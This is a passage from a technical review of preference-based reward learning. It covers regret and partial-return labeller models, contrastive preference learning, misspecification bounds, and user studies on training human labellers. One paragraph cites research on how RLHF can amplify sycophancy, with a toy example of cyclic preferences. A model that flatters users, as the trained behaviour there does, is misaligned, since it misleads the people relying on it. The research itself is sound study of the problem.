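Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later step counts. The score goes into the same logistic rule and cross-entropy loss as before. The learner then adjusts the policy to make the recorded answers likely, without learning a reward function or running reinforcement learning.

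For example, let α = 1 and ignore discounting. Suppose the current policy takes each of the two actions in segment A with probability 0.8, and each of the two in segment B with probability 0.1. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.98. If labellers prefer B, training makes the actions in B more probable.

Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret model. It also avoids the ambiguity that made partial return fail in the delivery game, where the answers did not determine a constant in the rewards. A policy cannot have such an undetermined constant, because its probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

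The main experiments used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Hejna and colleagues compared contrastive preference learning with a method that learns a reward function under partial return and then trains a policy on it. When the robot learned from images, contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and its networks had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. With one comparison for every two segments, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks. When the robot had direct information about its state, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six. However, a program generated the answers to the comparisons from estimates of regret, so these results don't show how well the method works with people's answers.

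For that, Hejna and colleagues reused human answers from the Preference Transformer study. Because there were so few answers, they first trained a model to predict the labeller's choices and used it to label more pairs. The table gives average scores; higher is better. The replay data come from earlier stages of an agent's training.

| Dataset | Human answers | Partial return | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
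|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, expert data | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, replay data | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, expert data | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, replay data | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Contrastive preference learning did better than partial return on three datasets and much worse on a fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in the fourth dataset didn't follow regret closely, because they came from one person who had planned rules in advance. If so, the labeller was probably consistent, but the rules didn't match the learner's model.

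### How much of the cost argument survives

Computation is no longer a reason to avoid the regret model when a designer needs only a policy. Contrastive preference learning can take less computation than the usual method with partial return, which still has to run reinforcement learning after learning a reward function. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on both contrastive preference learning and the regret model.

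The other possible grounds for choosing a model also favour regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) summarises earlier evidence that regret needs fewer labels, with both human and simulated answers. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, each model learned from answers that followed it exactly, so partial return did not do worse because of a mismatch between the model and the answers. With unlimited answers, regret can also always recover an equivalent reward function, which partial return cannot guarantee in general.

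Partial return still has some practical advantages. Some designers need an explicit reward function, either to inspect it or to train a new policy when the environment changes. Contrastive preference learning doesn't provide one, and it has other limitations:

- It needs to know how much the labeller discounts the future, which would be difficult to communicate.
- It uses a lot of memory when segments are long.
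- With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour untried actions. Hejna and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that favours actions in the data.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that much existing research uses partial return, and that people find it easier to calculate than regret.

Contrastive preference learning, which needs less computation, therefore weakens the case for asking labellers to use partial return but strengthens the case for helping them follow regret. The method depends on answers that follow regret, and it may have failed on the walking data because the labellers' answers did not. If labellers already tend to judge decisions, they may also need less help to follow regret than to follow partial return, which requires them to ignore everything outside the clip.

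### Earlier work on teaching people to teach machines

Knox and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that researchers could nudge people towards a better preference model. They asked which model described people best, and also which one people should ideally follow, based on how much people's answers would reveal. They preferred regret as the target, so the idea did not begin as a defence of partial return.

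Cakmak and Thomaz had made a similar proposal for robot learning in 2010. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* argued for improving the way people teach as well as the robots that learn from them. They explained the best strategy to ten people who were teaching a simulated robot to recognise pictures made of two coloured shapes. Only one of the ten taught the robot with the minimum of five examples, but the robots in this group still learned faster than those taught by ten people who had simply tried to use few examples.

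Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested the idea on a larger scale. In their first experiment, 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, and up to 14 other features did not matter. Half the workers received no advice on how to teach, but could earn extra pay for training the best robot with the fewest examples. The other half received these instructions:

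1. Show one angry face.
2. Change everything that doesn't matter, and show the new angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show the result as a face that is not angry.
4. Change that feature back, and repeat step 3 for each of the others that matter.

The first two examples show the robot which features it can ignore, and each later example confirms one feature it needs. Teaching it an angry face takes only four examples.

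After the minimum number of examples, robots with guided teachers correctly classified 82% of all possible faces on average, compared with 39% for robots with unguided teachers. Of the 80 guided teachers, 41 eventually gave enough information to identify the type of face exactly, compared with 17 of the 80 unguided teachers. Only 17 of the guided teachers followed the instructions perfectly, but 57 reported no problems, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing.

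The study shows that people can adapt to an algorithm and that imperfect compliance can still help. But the interface automatically labelled each face correctly, so the guidance affected only which faces people showed. Shaping preferences changes the answers themselves, and this study cannot show whether those answers would still mean the same thing.

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) came closer to reward learning because it dealt with inverse reinforcement learning. Cakmak and Lopes wrote instructions for human teachers based on an algorithm that picks the most informative demonstrations. The instructions proved useful in a user study.

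The benefits of such guidance may not last. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), people gave better demonstrations while they could see a score for their teaching, but kept little of the improvement without it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) report better results in *Training People to Reward Robots*, where guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the skill that people practised teaching and by 70% on skills they had not practised. Chan and colleagues' objection that every new labeller needs training becomes stronger if the training also has to be repeated.

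### What the case depends on

The case for shaping assumes that labellers can follow the chosen model most of the time. Suppose a designer uses partial return and every comparison is between segments A and B from the coin example. Without intervention, the learner gives the coin a value of about −3. If half the labellers start to count only what is on the screen and the rest still choose by regret, 61% will choose A and the learner will give the coin a value of about −0.45. This is closer to the true value of 1, but a system trained on it would still avoid coins. About two-thirds of labellers would have to comply for the value to become positive.

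The designer also has to choose a suitable model, because answers can follow a model perfectly and still contain little information. For example, Christiano and colleagues' simulated labeller rated many pairs of Atari clips as ties. Training people to answer the same way would remove the mismatch between their answers and the model, but they would no longer tell the learner which player was closer to scoring.

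Finally, the training must not change what labellers want. If practice at counting immediate rewards makes someone care less about later ones, the learner may accurately recover a reward function that the training has altered. Higher conformance would not reveal the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their subjects the reward function, and people with goals of their own may respond differently.

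## What a mismatch between labellers and model costs

Changing the preference model or how labellers answer takes work, and neither is worth doing if the mismatch causes little damage. Some mismatches don't change which policy is best, but others produce a wrong reward function that collecting more answers does not improve.

### Mistaking regret for reward

The delivery game suggested one common mismatch, in which people answer roughly by regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return. Knox and colleagues analysed this case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

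Both models add up one number per step. Under partial return it is the reward, and under regret it is the negative of the step's regret, which researchers call the optimal advantage:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A learner that assumes partial return finds the step scores that best explain the labellers' answers and uses them as rewards. If the answers are based on regret, those scores are the advantages, which are 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action.

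This works only if the learner can give every action in every state its own score. In the coin example, the learner could adjust only the coin's value, so it learned a negative value for coins instead.

A system that has the correct advantages can act optimally by taking the action with the highest advantage in each state, so it needs no planning or further training.

Treating the advantages as rewards and running reinforcement learning on them also works, though it wastes effort. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0, and a policy that always takes an action with an advantage of 0 reaches that maximum. The best policies are therefore the same as under the labeller's own reward function. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future total is always 0.

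Advantages can even speed up reinforcement learning, because they show immediately whether an action was good. In simulations on 100 small grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned scores than from the true rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that this analysis may explain why methods based on partial return have worked so well, even though people do not seem to base their answers on partial return.

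### Errors that make a system loop or give up

The learned scores are estimates, so the highest score in a state may not be exactly 0. As in the delivery game, the learner could also add the same constant to every step's score without changing its predictions for comparisons between segments of equal length.

For example, suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the goal is three moves away. Driving into a wall wastes one move, so its advantage is −1. Hitting a nearby sheep ends the task with a total of −10 instead of −3, so its advantage is −7. The table shows the total scores when the learner adds the same constant to every step.

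| Constant | Three moves to the goal | Driving into the wall | Hitting the sheep | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 each time | −7 | Going to the goal |
| +2 | 6 | +1 each time | −5 | Driving into the wall forever |
| −5 | −15 | −6 each time | −12 | Hitting the sheep |

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot show which row is right. But in every row, moving towards the goal scores higher than any other single action, so a system that picks the highest-scoring action at each step will reach the goal in all three cases. A system goes wrong only if it treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over time.

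Very small errors can also matter if the best policy is to continue forever. If the learner scores each of the best steps at −0.01 instead of 0, the total for continuing falls without limit, so any way of ending the task looks better.

Knox and colleagues predicted these failures from the best loop, the segment with the highest total score among those that start and end in the same state. A system that treats the scores as rewards will never finish the task if that total is positive, and will always try to finish if it is negative. This prediction assumes deterministic transitions and no discounting.

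The researchers tested the prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 grids of at most ten cells, with between 10 and 1,000 simulated answers per run. Treating the scores as rewards and picking the highest score led to different performance in only 75 runs. The best loop correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those, and both methods were close to optimal in the other two. However, the researchers could not explain what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer cannot rely on it having the desired sign.

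### Including what happens after the end

Knox and colleagues determine the constant by letting segments run past the end of the task. Nothing happens in these extra steps, and each has a reward of 0. When a labeller compares a finished task with one still in progress, their choice shows how the ordinary steps compare with a step worth 0.

They tested this on 30 random grids with three-move segments. The extra steps brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially with more answers, but did not bring it all the way. Systems that treated the scores as rewards performed poorly without the extra steps. Picking the highest score at each step worked about equally well with or without them. (The captions of two figures in the paper attribute the improvement to the other method, but the discussion of those figures supports this reading.)

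The researchers also tried shifting the scores in each state so that the highest was exactly 0. On 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two ways of using the scores. They advise against the shift because labellers might have answered by partial return after all. The scores would then be real rewards, and shifting them could change which policies are best.

A program generated all the answers in these experiments, so the results show what happens when labellers follow the regret model, but not how closely people follow it.

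### How large the error can be

Researchers have also studied how wrong a learned reward function can be when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. Most of this theoretical work concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error as its divergence from the person's behaviour, which is 0 if the model predicts that behaviour perfectly.

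In tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle, a small mismatch between a person and the assumed model can make the learned reward function badly wrong. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the learned reward function's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

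The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might steer as the model predicts except for a narrow spike of extra probability at 12.31 degrees, the angle in the recording. The spike hardly affects the overall divergence, but the learner's data contain only that angle. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's departures from the model would have to match the dataset.

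For the optimistic answer, write θ for the numbers that describe the true reward function and θ̂ for the learner's estimate. Then:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which both the person and the model must satisfy. Roughly, if raising a reward has already made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the assumption, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

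If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the average squared error is at most 0.4. Estimating the divergence from a known bias is harder. Hong and colleagues give a formula for short-sighted people, but its bound can be too loose to be useful. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 720. The theorem supports improving the model, but it does not give a designer a realistic estimate of the remaining error.

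Besides simple grids, their experiments used a game called Lunar Lander, in which the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from how someone flew the craft. Ten people provided demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the pilot, ranging from a near-perfect one to this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the models became more accurate, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake.

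This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the learner had to estimate only one number and the most accurate model in the series was the same policy used in place of people.

### Which errors leave the best policy intact

The distance between two reward functions can be a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward can create a large distance without changing which policy is best. Two reward functions with tiny values can be close together but rank every policy in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues on this point. They also object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

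Their own earlier work avoids distances. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner with unlimited demonstrations would find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, or with the same ranking of all policies. The answer depends on what the learner assumes:

| Assumption about the person | Errors that keep the best policies | Errors that keep the full ranking |
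|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions with more expected reward more often | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Trades reward against keeping behaviour varied | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety |
| Always acts optimally | None | None |

According to the first row, designers who want only the best policy can use a model that is wrong about how often people make each kind of mistake, as long as people choose the best actions most often.

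Reward learning has no such tolerance for a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose a person takes a small prize today over a large one next year because they care little about next year. A learner that assumes they are patient will infer that they don't much want the large prize. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every natural model loses its guarantee when it gets either the discount factor or the effects of actions wrong.

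The guarantee is strict, because it requires exactly the same best policies. Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to produce similar policies. But in their 2024 paper, they measured the errors and concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function.

The two groups disagree partly because they test different things. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues looked at a few plausible biases in a few tasks. A designer with a narrow task and a good idea of how people behave in it has more reason for optimism than one who needs the learned reward function to work in every setting.

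Comparisons do avoid one source of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that inference can fail catastrophically if the learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In a comparison, the learner knows the options because they are the two segments shown on the screen.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

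Skalse and Abate's theorems cover demonstrations, but they rest on a lemma that applies to any data generated from a reward function, including comparisons. According to the lemma, a model tolerates a mismatch if two conditions hold:

1. The model recovers a good enough reward function when people do follow it.
2. People's actual answers are the ones that the model would predict for some equivalent reward function.

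When the learner assumes partial return, answers based on regret meet the second condition, with the advantages as the equivalent reward function. But the first condition fails in tasks that can end, because the constant is undetermined. This failure comes from the partial return model, so it would remain even if every labeller followed that model perfectly.

Results with human labellers fit this explanation. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to answer by regret, a learner that assumed partial return still recovered good reward functions. The same learner did poorly with answers from people trained to use partial return, and the researchers suspect that those answers did not determine the reward function. Closing the gap between labellers and model can therefore lead to a worse reward function if answers that fit the model are hard to learn from.

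Other mismatches violate the logistic rule itself. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce the answers, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data converges to the scores whose predictions are closest to the real answers on average. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in that average.

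The result therefore depends partly on which pairs the designer chose. In the coin example, a second kind of comparison changed the coin's learned value, even though the labellers were the same.

The best-fitting scores can even reverse people's overall preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an artificial example with four responses to a prompt, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. When weighted by how common each response is, the preferences favour a and b overall. But the best-fitting scores give c and d the higher average reward, even with unlimited data.

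Small departures from the model matter most when labellers are nearly unanimous. The Bradley-Terry model calculates the odds of preferring A to C by multiplying the odds of preferring A to B by the odds of preferring B to C. If 99% prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B, the model predicts an even split between A and C. If the first figure rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that 91% will prefer A to C. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) identifies when this sensitivity arises and confirms it in experiments with language models.

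*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a wrong reward function can do only limited harm, because the policy's loss is no larger than the learner's worst error about the difference in reward between two responses. If the learner never misjudges a difference by more than 0.2, the policy loses at most 0.2. The result does not show how large an error a particular mismatch will cause.

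### What more data can fix

A designer who suspects a mismatch can ask what would happen to the policy if labellers gave many more answers.

Some mismatches are harmless regardless of the amount of data. Answers based on regret are one example, provided that the environment stays the same, the learner can score every action separately, and the system either picks the highest-scoring action at each step or has learned from segments that continue past the end of the episode. Under these conditions, a designer has little reason to change the model or retrain labellers.

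Inconsistent answers average out if the model already allows for them. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. Performance followed the same kind of trend as without noise, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more data. But they generated the noise from the Bradley-Terry model, so the answers still fit the model.

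Careless answers that the model does not account for, by contrast, can distort the size of the differences it learns. Suppose labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the learner uses the plain logistic rule. With unlimited direct comparisons, it would estimate true differences of 1, 3 and 6 between segments as about 0.9, 2.3 and 2.9. This keeps them in the right order but shrinks the largest by about half.

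This can change decisions that involve risk. For example, a shortcut might gain 1 but have a 20% chance of losing 6. It loses 0.2 on average under the true values, but appears to gain about 0.3 under the learned values. More answers would only make the learner more confident in the wrong values, so the designer has to change the model to allow for careless answers or find a way to make labellers more careful.

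More data also reinforces the error when labellers have a consistent habit that the model attributes to the wrong reward function. For example, labellers may be more short-sighted than the model assumes, or they may look ahead when the learner can only adjust the value of a coin. A designer most needs to change either the model or the answers in these cases.

Pukdee and colleagues' result suggests that a designer can look for such cases by collecting two large datasets with different mixes of pairs and fitting the same model to each. If the labellers follow the model and the pairs are informative enough, both datasets should produce equivalent reward functions. If the reward functions still lead to different policies as the datasets grow, collecting more answers of the same kind will not help.

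This check would miss labellers who answer by regret, because advantages can fit their answers perfectly in both datasets. The mistake may appear only when the environment changes. If a road closes, the true rewards for reaching the destination and avoiding sheep still apply, but the learned scores would keep favouring turns towards the closed road.

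## Whether labellers can be brought to follow a model

A designer can correct a harmful mismatch through the labellers only if they will answer as the model predicts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in five experiments, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Labellers' preferences followed the partial return model much more closely when they had training or saw the relevant numbers. Their preferences shifted less towards the regret model, partly because they already followed it more closely than partial return without help.

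### How the experiments measured conformance

All five experiments used games on a grid, and subjects learned the rewards before making any comparisons. Four experiments used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study, again with segments of up to three moves. The reward-learning algorithm received the subjects' answers but not the rewards.

The researchers randomly assigned subjects to a control group or to one of two intervention groups, each with a different target model. The tasks in four of the experiments had no randomness, so regret and the change in expected return made the same predictions.

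There were two measures of conformance:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that match the noiseless version of the model, which always picks the segment with the better score. Labellers could also answer that the segments were equally good, so 50% is not necessarily what guessing would produce.
- **Loss** is the cross-entropy loss of the usual logistic model, given the true rewards. The researchers multiplied the rewards by 25 different constants and used whichever gave the lowest loss. This allows for the fact that some groups answer more consistently than others.

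To see whether the answers led to better reward functions, the researchers divided them into equal batches and scored the policy learned from each batch, as Knox and colleagues had done. If R is the policy's average return under the true rewards, the score is:

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

As before, a policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9. For example, if random driving returned −60 on average and the best driving returned 40, a near-optimal policy would return more than 30. The researchers repeated the division ten times and counted how often a batch produced a near-optimal policy.

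### What the labellers saw

In the display experiment, the partial return group (39 subjects) saw the partial return of each segment, labelled "score", along with the rewards that made it up. The regret group (43 subjects) saw three figures: the best possible score from the start, the best possible score after the moves in the segment, and the difference between them, which is the regret. The interface called the regret the "opportunity cost". The control group (42 subjects) saw only the two segments.

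Everyone had seen these figures while playing the practice maps, and nobody told them to use the figures when comparing segments. The experiment was a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate the figures would already know the reward function and would not need labellers.

The training experiment tested something that designers could do in practice. It had ten subjects in each group. Those in the partial return group went through these steps:

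1. They saw the "score so far" as they played, then calculated it themselves for three segments and received feedback.
2. They compared six pairs of segments without guidance.
3. They learned the rule, which was to prefer the segment with the higher score so far. After a worked example, they compared six more pairs and received feedback on each.
4. They learned what not to do, such as choosing a path because the van looked likely to earn more later. They then compared another six pairs with feedback.

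The regret group followed the same steps with a different figure, the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both segments in a pair started from the same cell, so the one with the higher figure always had less regret. The control group learned what "score so far" meant, but received no rule and no practice in comparing segments.

Each subject then compared 50 pairs from the main map, and all three groups worked through the same 500 pairs. The researchers set the pay at $15 an hour, based on the typical time in a pilot study. This came to $7.50 in the training experiment, or about half an hour of work. Subjects who learned no rule needed only about half that time, so the training took roughly 15 minutes per labeller.

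A designer who doesn't know the reward function cannot train labellers on the task itself, because there would be no correct answers to give as feedback. In the transfer experiment, subjects therefore trained on the delivery game and then labelled segments from another game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. The rewards in the second game are 50 for reaching Earth, −100 for the worst ending, −5 for an ordinary move, −15 for a move through an asteroid field, 3 for a gold nugget and −1 for space junk. All three groups, again with ten subjects each, learned the rewards of both games.

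The question experiment dropped the training and changed only the wording of the question, with nine subjects in each group. To choose the wording, the researchers proposed questions themselves, shortlisted three for each model and held a vote. For partial return, they rejected "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which may have been a better choice than the winner. If the task ends with the segment, no later reward is possible, so a labeller who naturally thinks ahead would give the same answer as one who adds up the score.

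The tunnel experiment also changed only the question, but it used a version of the delivery game that involved chance. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, at no extra cost. Entering is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van comes out. This separates regret from the change in expected return, which depends on luck as well as on the decision. Each group had ten subjects.

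These are the questions that each group answered:

| Experiment | Group | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Display | All groups | "Which shows better behavior?" |
| Training and transfer | Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| | Partial return | "Which path has the highest score so far?" |
| | Regret | "Which path has the highest biggest possible final score?" |
| Question | Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
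| | Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| | Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |
| Tunnel | Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| | Change in expected return | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" |
| | Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

### How far the answers moved

The next table shows how often the noiseless target model predicted the answers. The last two columns show whether the logistic model fitted the intervention group better than the control group, and whether the answers led to near-optimal policies more often.

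| Experiment | Target model | Control | Intervention | Better fit (lower loss) | More near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 | No |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Transfer | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
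| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Tunnel | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Without an intervention, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did in all four experiments that compared the two. This agrees with Knox and colleagues' earlier finding. It also means that labellers' answers started further from partial return, whose accuracy rose by 10 to 27 percentage points with an intervention. The accuracy of regret rose by 20 points when labellers could see the regret figure and by 7 points after training in the same game, but fell slightly in the other three experiments.

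The gains in the display experiment are probably smaller than they look, because the groups did not compare the same mix of pairs. Pairs in which one segment ended early made up 21% of the control group's answers, 46% of the partial return group's and 41% of the regret group's. Such pairs are probably easier to predict, since reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. If the models predicted all of them correctly, the different mix alone could have raised accuracy from 48.6% to about 65% for partial return, and from 55.9% to about 67% for regret. Even in this extreme case, about 9 or 10 percentage points of each gain would remain.

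Training influenced people more reliably. All the groups in the training experiment compared the same pairs, and the accuracy of partial return still rose by 22 points. But about a quarter of the answers did not match the rule, even though subjects had just practised it and only had to add up three moves. Ties may account for some of these answers, because many short paths in the delivery game have the same score.

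Success in practice did not predict who would follow the rule later. In the partial return group, all subjects followed the rule equally often in the last six practice pairs, so their practice results could not predict differences in the main task. In the regret group, the correlation between practice and the main task was −0.14 and not significant, but with only ten people, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

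Changing the question had less effect. Asking about "immediate outcomes" brought people's answers closer to the partial return model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that these labellers still looked ahead, tending to favour the segment that left the van in a better position.

Asking about "better decision-making" had no clear effect in either experiment. In the question experiment, the loss fell slightly, but accuracy also fell, from 69.9% to 68.7%. This can happen because the loss depends on how confident the wrong predictions were as well as how many there were. The paper's summary table has a tick for accuracy, which according to its key means a non-significant change in the intended direction, but the change was in the opposite direction.

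In the tunnel experiment, asking people which path they would "prefer to start with" did not significantly increase conformance with the change in expected return, but it made their answers fit the regret model significantly better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this as evidence that wording can influence people in unintended ways. The better fit could also be due to chance, since it was one of many comparisons and the researchers had not predicted it.

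### Why training towards regret did not transfer

Training towards partial return worked in the new game, but training towards regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. These subjects had to learn one game, then a demanding calculation, and then a second game with different rewards. Partial return is easier to calculate, so the other group could manage this more easily.

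A survey after the task gives this explanation some support. Subjects answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at working out the figure? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. In the original training experiment, where subjects learned only one game, there was no significant difference on either question. The regret group did not seem to be resisting its rule, because its members agreed with it more than the partial return group agreed with theirs.

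However, 2.4 out of 7 is still close to "very easy", so the subjects did not report much trouble focusing. The answers to the second question suggest a simpler explanation, that the calculation was hard. To find the highest possible final score, a labeller has to work out the best route from the end of each segment. Practice on delivery maps may not help much with a map of asteroid fields, whether or not the labeller is tired. A fall in accuracy over the 50 pairs would be better evidence of fatigue.

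The control group also contributed to the result. Between the training and transfer experiments, the accuracy of regret fell by about 3 points in the trained group, from 75.4% to 72.6%, and rose by about 4 points in the control group, from 68.8% to 72.9%. With ten people in each group, differences of this size could be due to who happened to take part.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the control group already followed regret quite closely, which left less room for improvement. But more than a quarter of its answers did not match the noiseless regret model, so training could still have made a difference. People may follow regret reasonably well by intuition, and teaching them to calculate it may replace a quick judgement with a slow and error-prone one. The researchers suggest training people's intuition about good decisions instead, but they have not yet tested this.

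The successful transfer to partial return is encouraging, but the two games were very similar. Both had a grid, one destination, a disastrous ending and a cost for each move. Subjects in the transfer experiment also learned the new game's rewards before labelling it. On a real project, labellers would have to apply the rule to values that nobody had written down.

### Effects on the learned reward functions

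Reward functions were generally better when labellers followed the model more closely. In the display experiment, answers from the partial return group led to near-optimal policies more often than answers from the control group at every batch size except the largest, where the two groups did equally well. The regret group showed a similar pattern.

The main exception was training towards partial return in the delivery game, where the segment pairs apparently did not contain enough information for that model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correctly mark this as a failure in their summary table, but wrongly write in their conclusion that all the training interventions led to better reward functions.

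Policies also improved in some cases where conformance did not. Training towards regret did not make answers in the space game fit the regret model better, but those answers still produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's. Asking about better decision-making had the same effect in the question experiment. In the tunnel experiment, that question helped with large batches but made no difference or did harm with small ones.

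One possible reason is that some answers matter more than others for finding the best policy, so a group could do better on those without being more accurate overall. The differences may also be due to chance. The researchers compared curves and did not test the results for statistical significance. Dividing the same answers in ten different ways smooths the curves but adds no labellers.

These results are therefore weaker evidence than the conformance results. They show that shaping can improve learned rewards, but not that increasing conformance will reliably do so.

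### Whether subjects simply understood the rewards better

Extra training might have improved people's answers without changing how they compared segments. Subjects who spent longer with the game, or who saw more figures, may have understood the rewards better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that all subjects had to pass a test on the game, so they already understood the rewards fairly well. They add that if one group had simply learned the rewards better than the others, both preference models should have predicted that group's answers best. In the display, training and question experiments, each model instead had the lowest loss on the group that the researchers had steered towards that model.

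This is convincing for partial return. In the training experiment, the regret model fitted the partial return group worse than the control group. Following a rule that ignores the future would explain this move away from regret, but better knowledge of the rewards would not.

The reply is less convincing for regret. Labellers trained to follow the regret model also gave answers that fitted the partial return model at least as well as the control group's did. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from understanding the game better, since the regret group had to study it in more depth to work out the best routes.

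In the tunnel experiment, both models had the lowest loss on the group that was asked which path they would "prefer to start with", a pattern that the researchers say would indicate better understanding. All three groups had the same training, so the question may have encouraged more careful answers, or the ten people in that group may have been better at the game. Either would explain the unexpected shift towards regret even if people compared segments in the same way as before.

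### Calculation and judgement

Subjects in every experiment learned the rewards as points, so someone in the partial return group could follow the rule by adding up the points on each path (−1, −1 and +1, for example) and comparing the totals. The experiments show that people can do this sum and will use it when a researcher asks them to.

Labellers on a real project have no list of how many points each event is worth. To compare two clips of a robot clearing a table, they must decide how bad it is to drop a spoon and how good it is to stack a plate, and then ignore what the robot seems about to do next. They might find this much harder than arithmetic and do it less consistently. The inconsistency would be difficult to detect because there would be no true rewards to check their answers against.

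The question experiment is closer to ordinary labelling because its questions did not mention scores, but it also produced smaller effects. However, the subjects still knew the rewards, and those in the partial return group could have taken "immediate outcomes" to mean the score.

The training and transfer experiments also varied both the training and the question, so their results do not show how much of the effect came from each. Subjects in the intervention groups received training and then answered a question that named the figure they had learned. The control group had no such training and answered "Which path do you prefer?"

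This matters because rewording a question takes little effort, while training labellers takes time. In the question experiment, new wording alone raised the accuracy of partial return by 10 points, while training and new wording together raised it by 22. A more direct question might have achieved more. The control group already knew what "score so far" meant, so the researchers could have asked another group with the same background which path had the highest score so far. If that group had done as well as the trained group, the trained group's practice would have been unnecessary.

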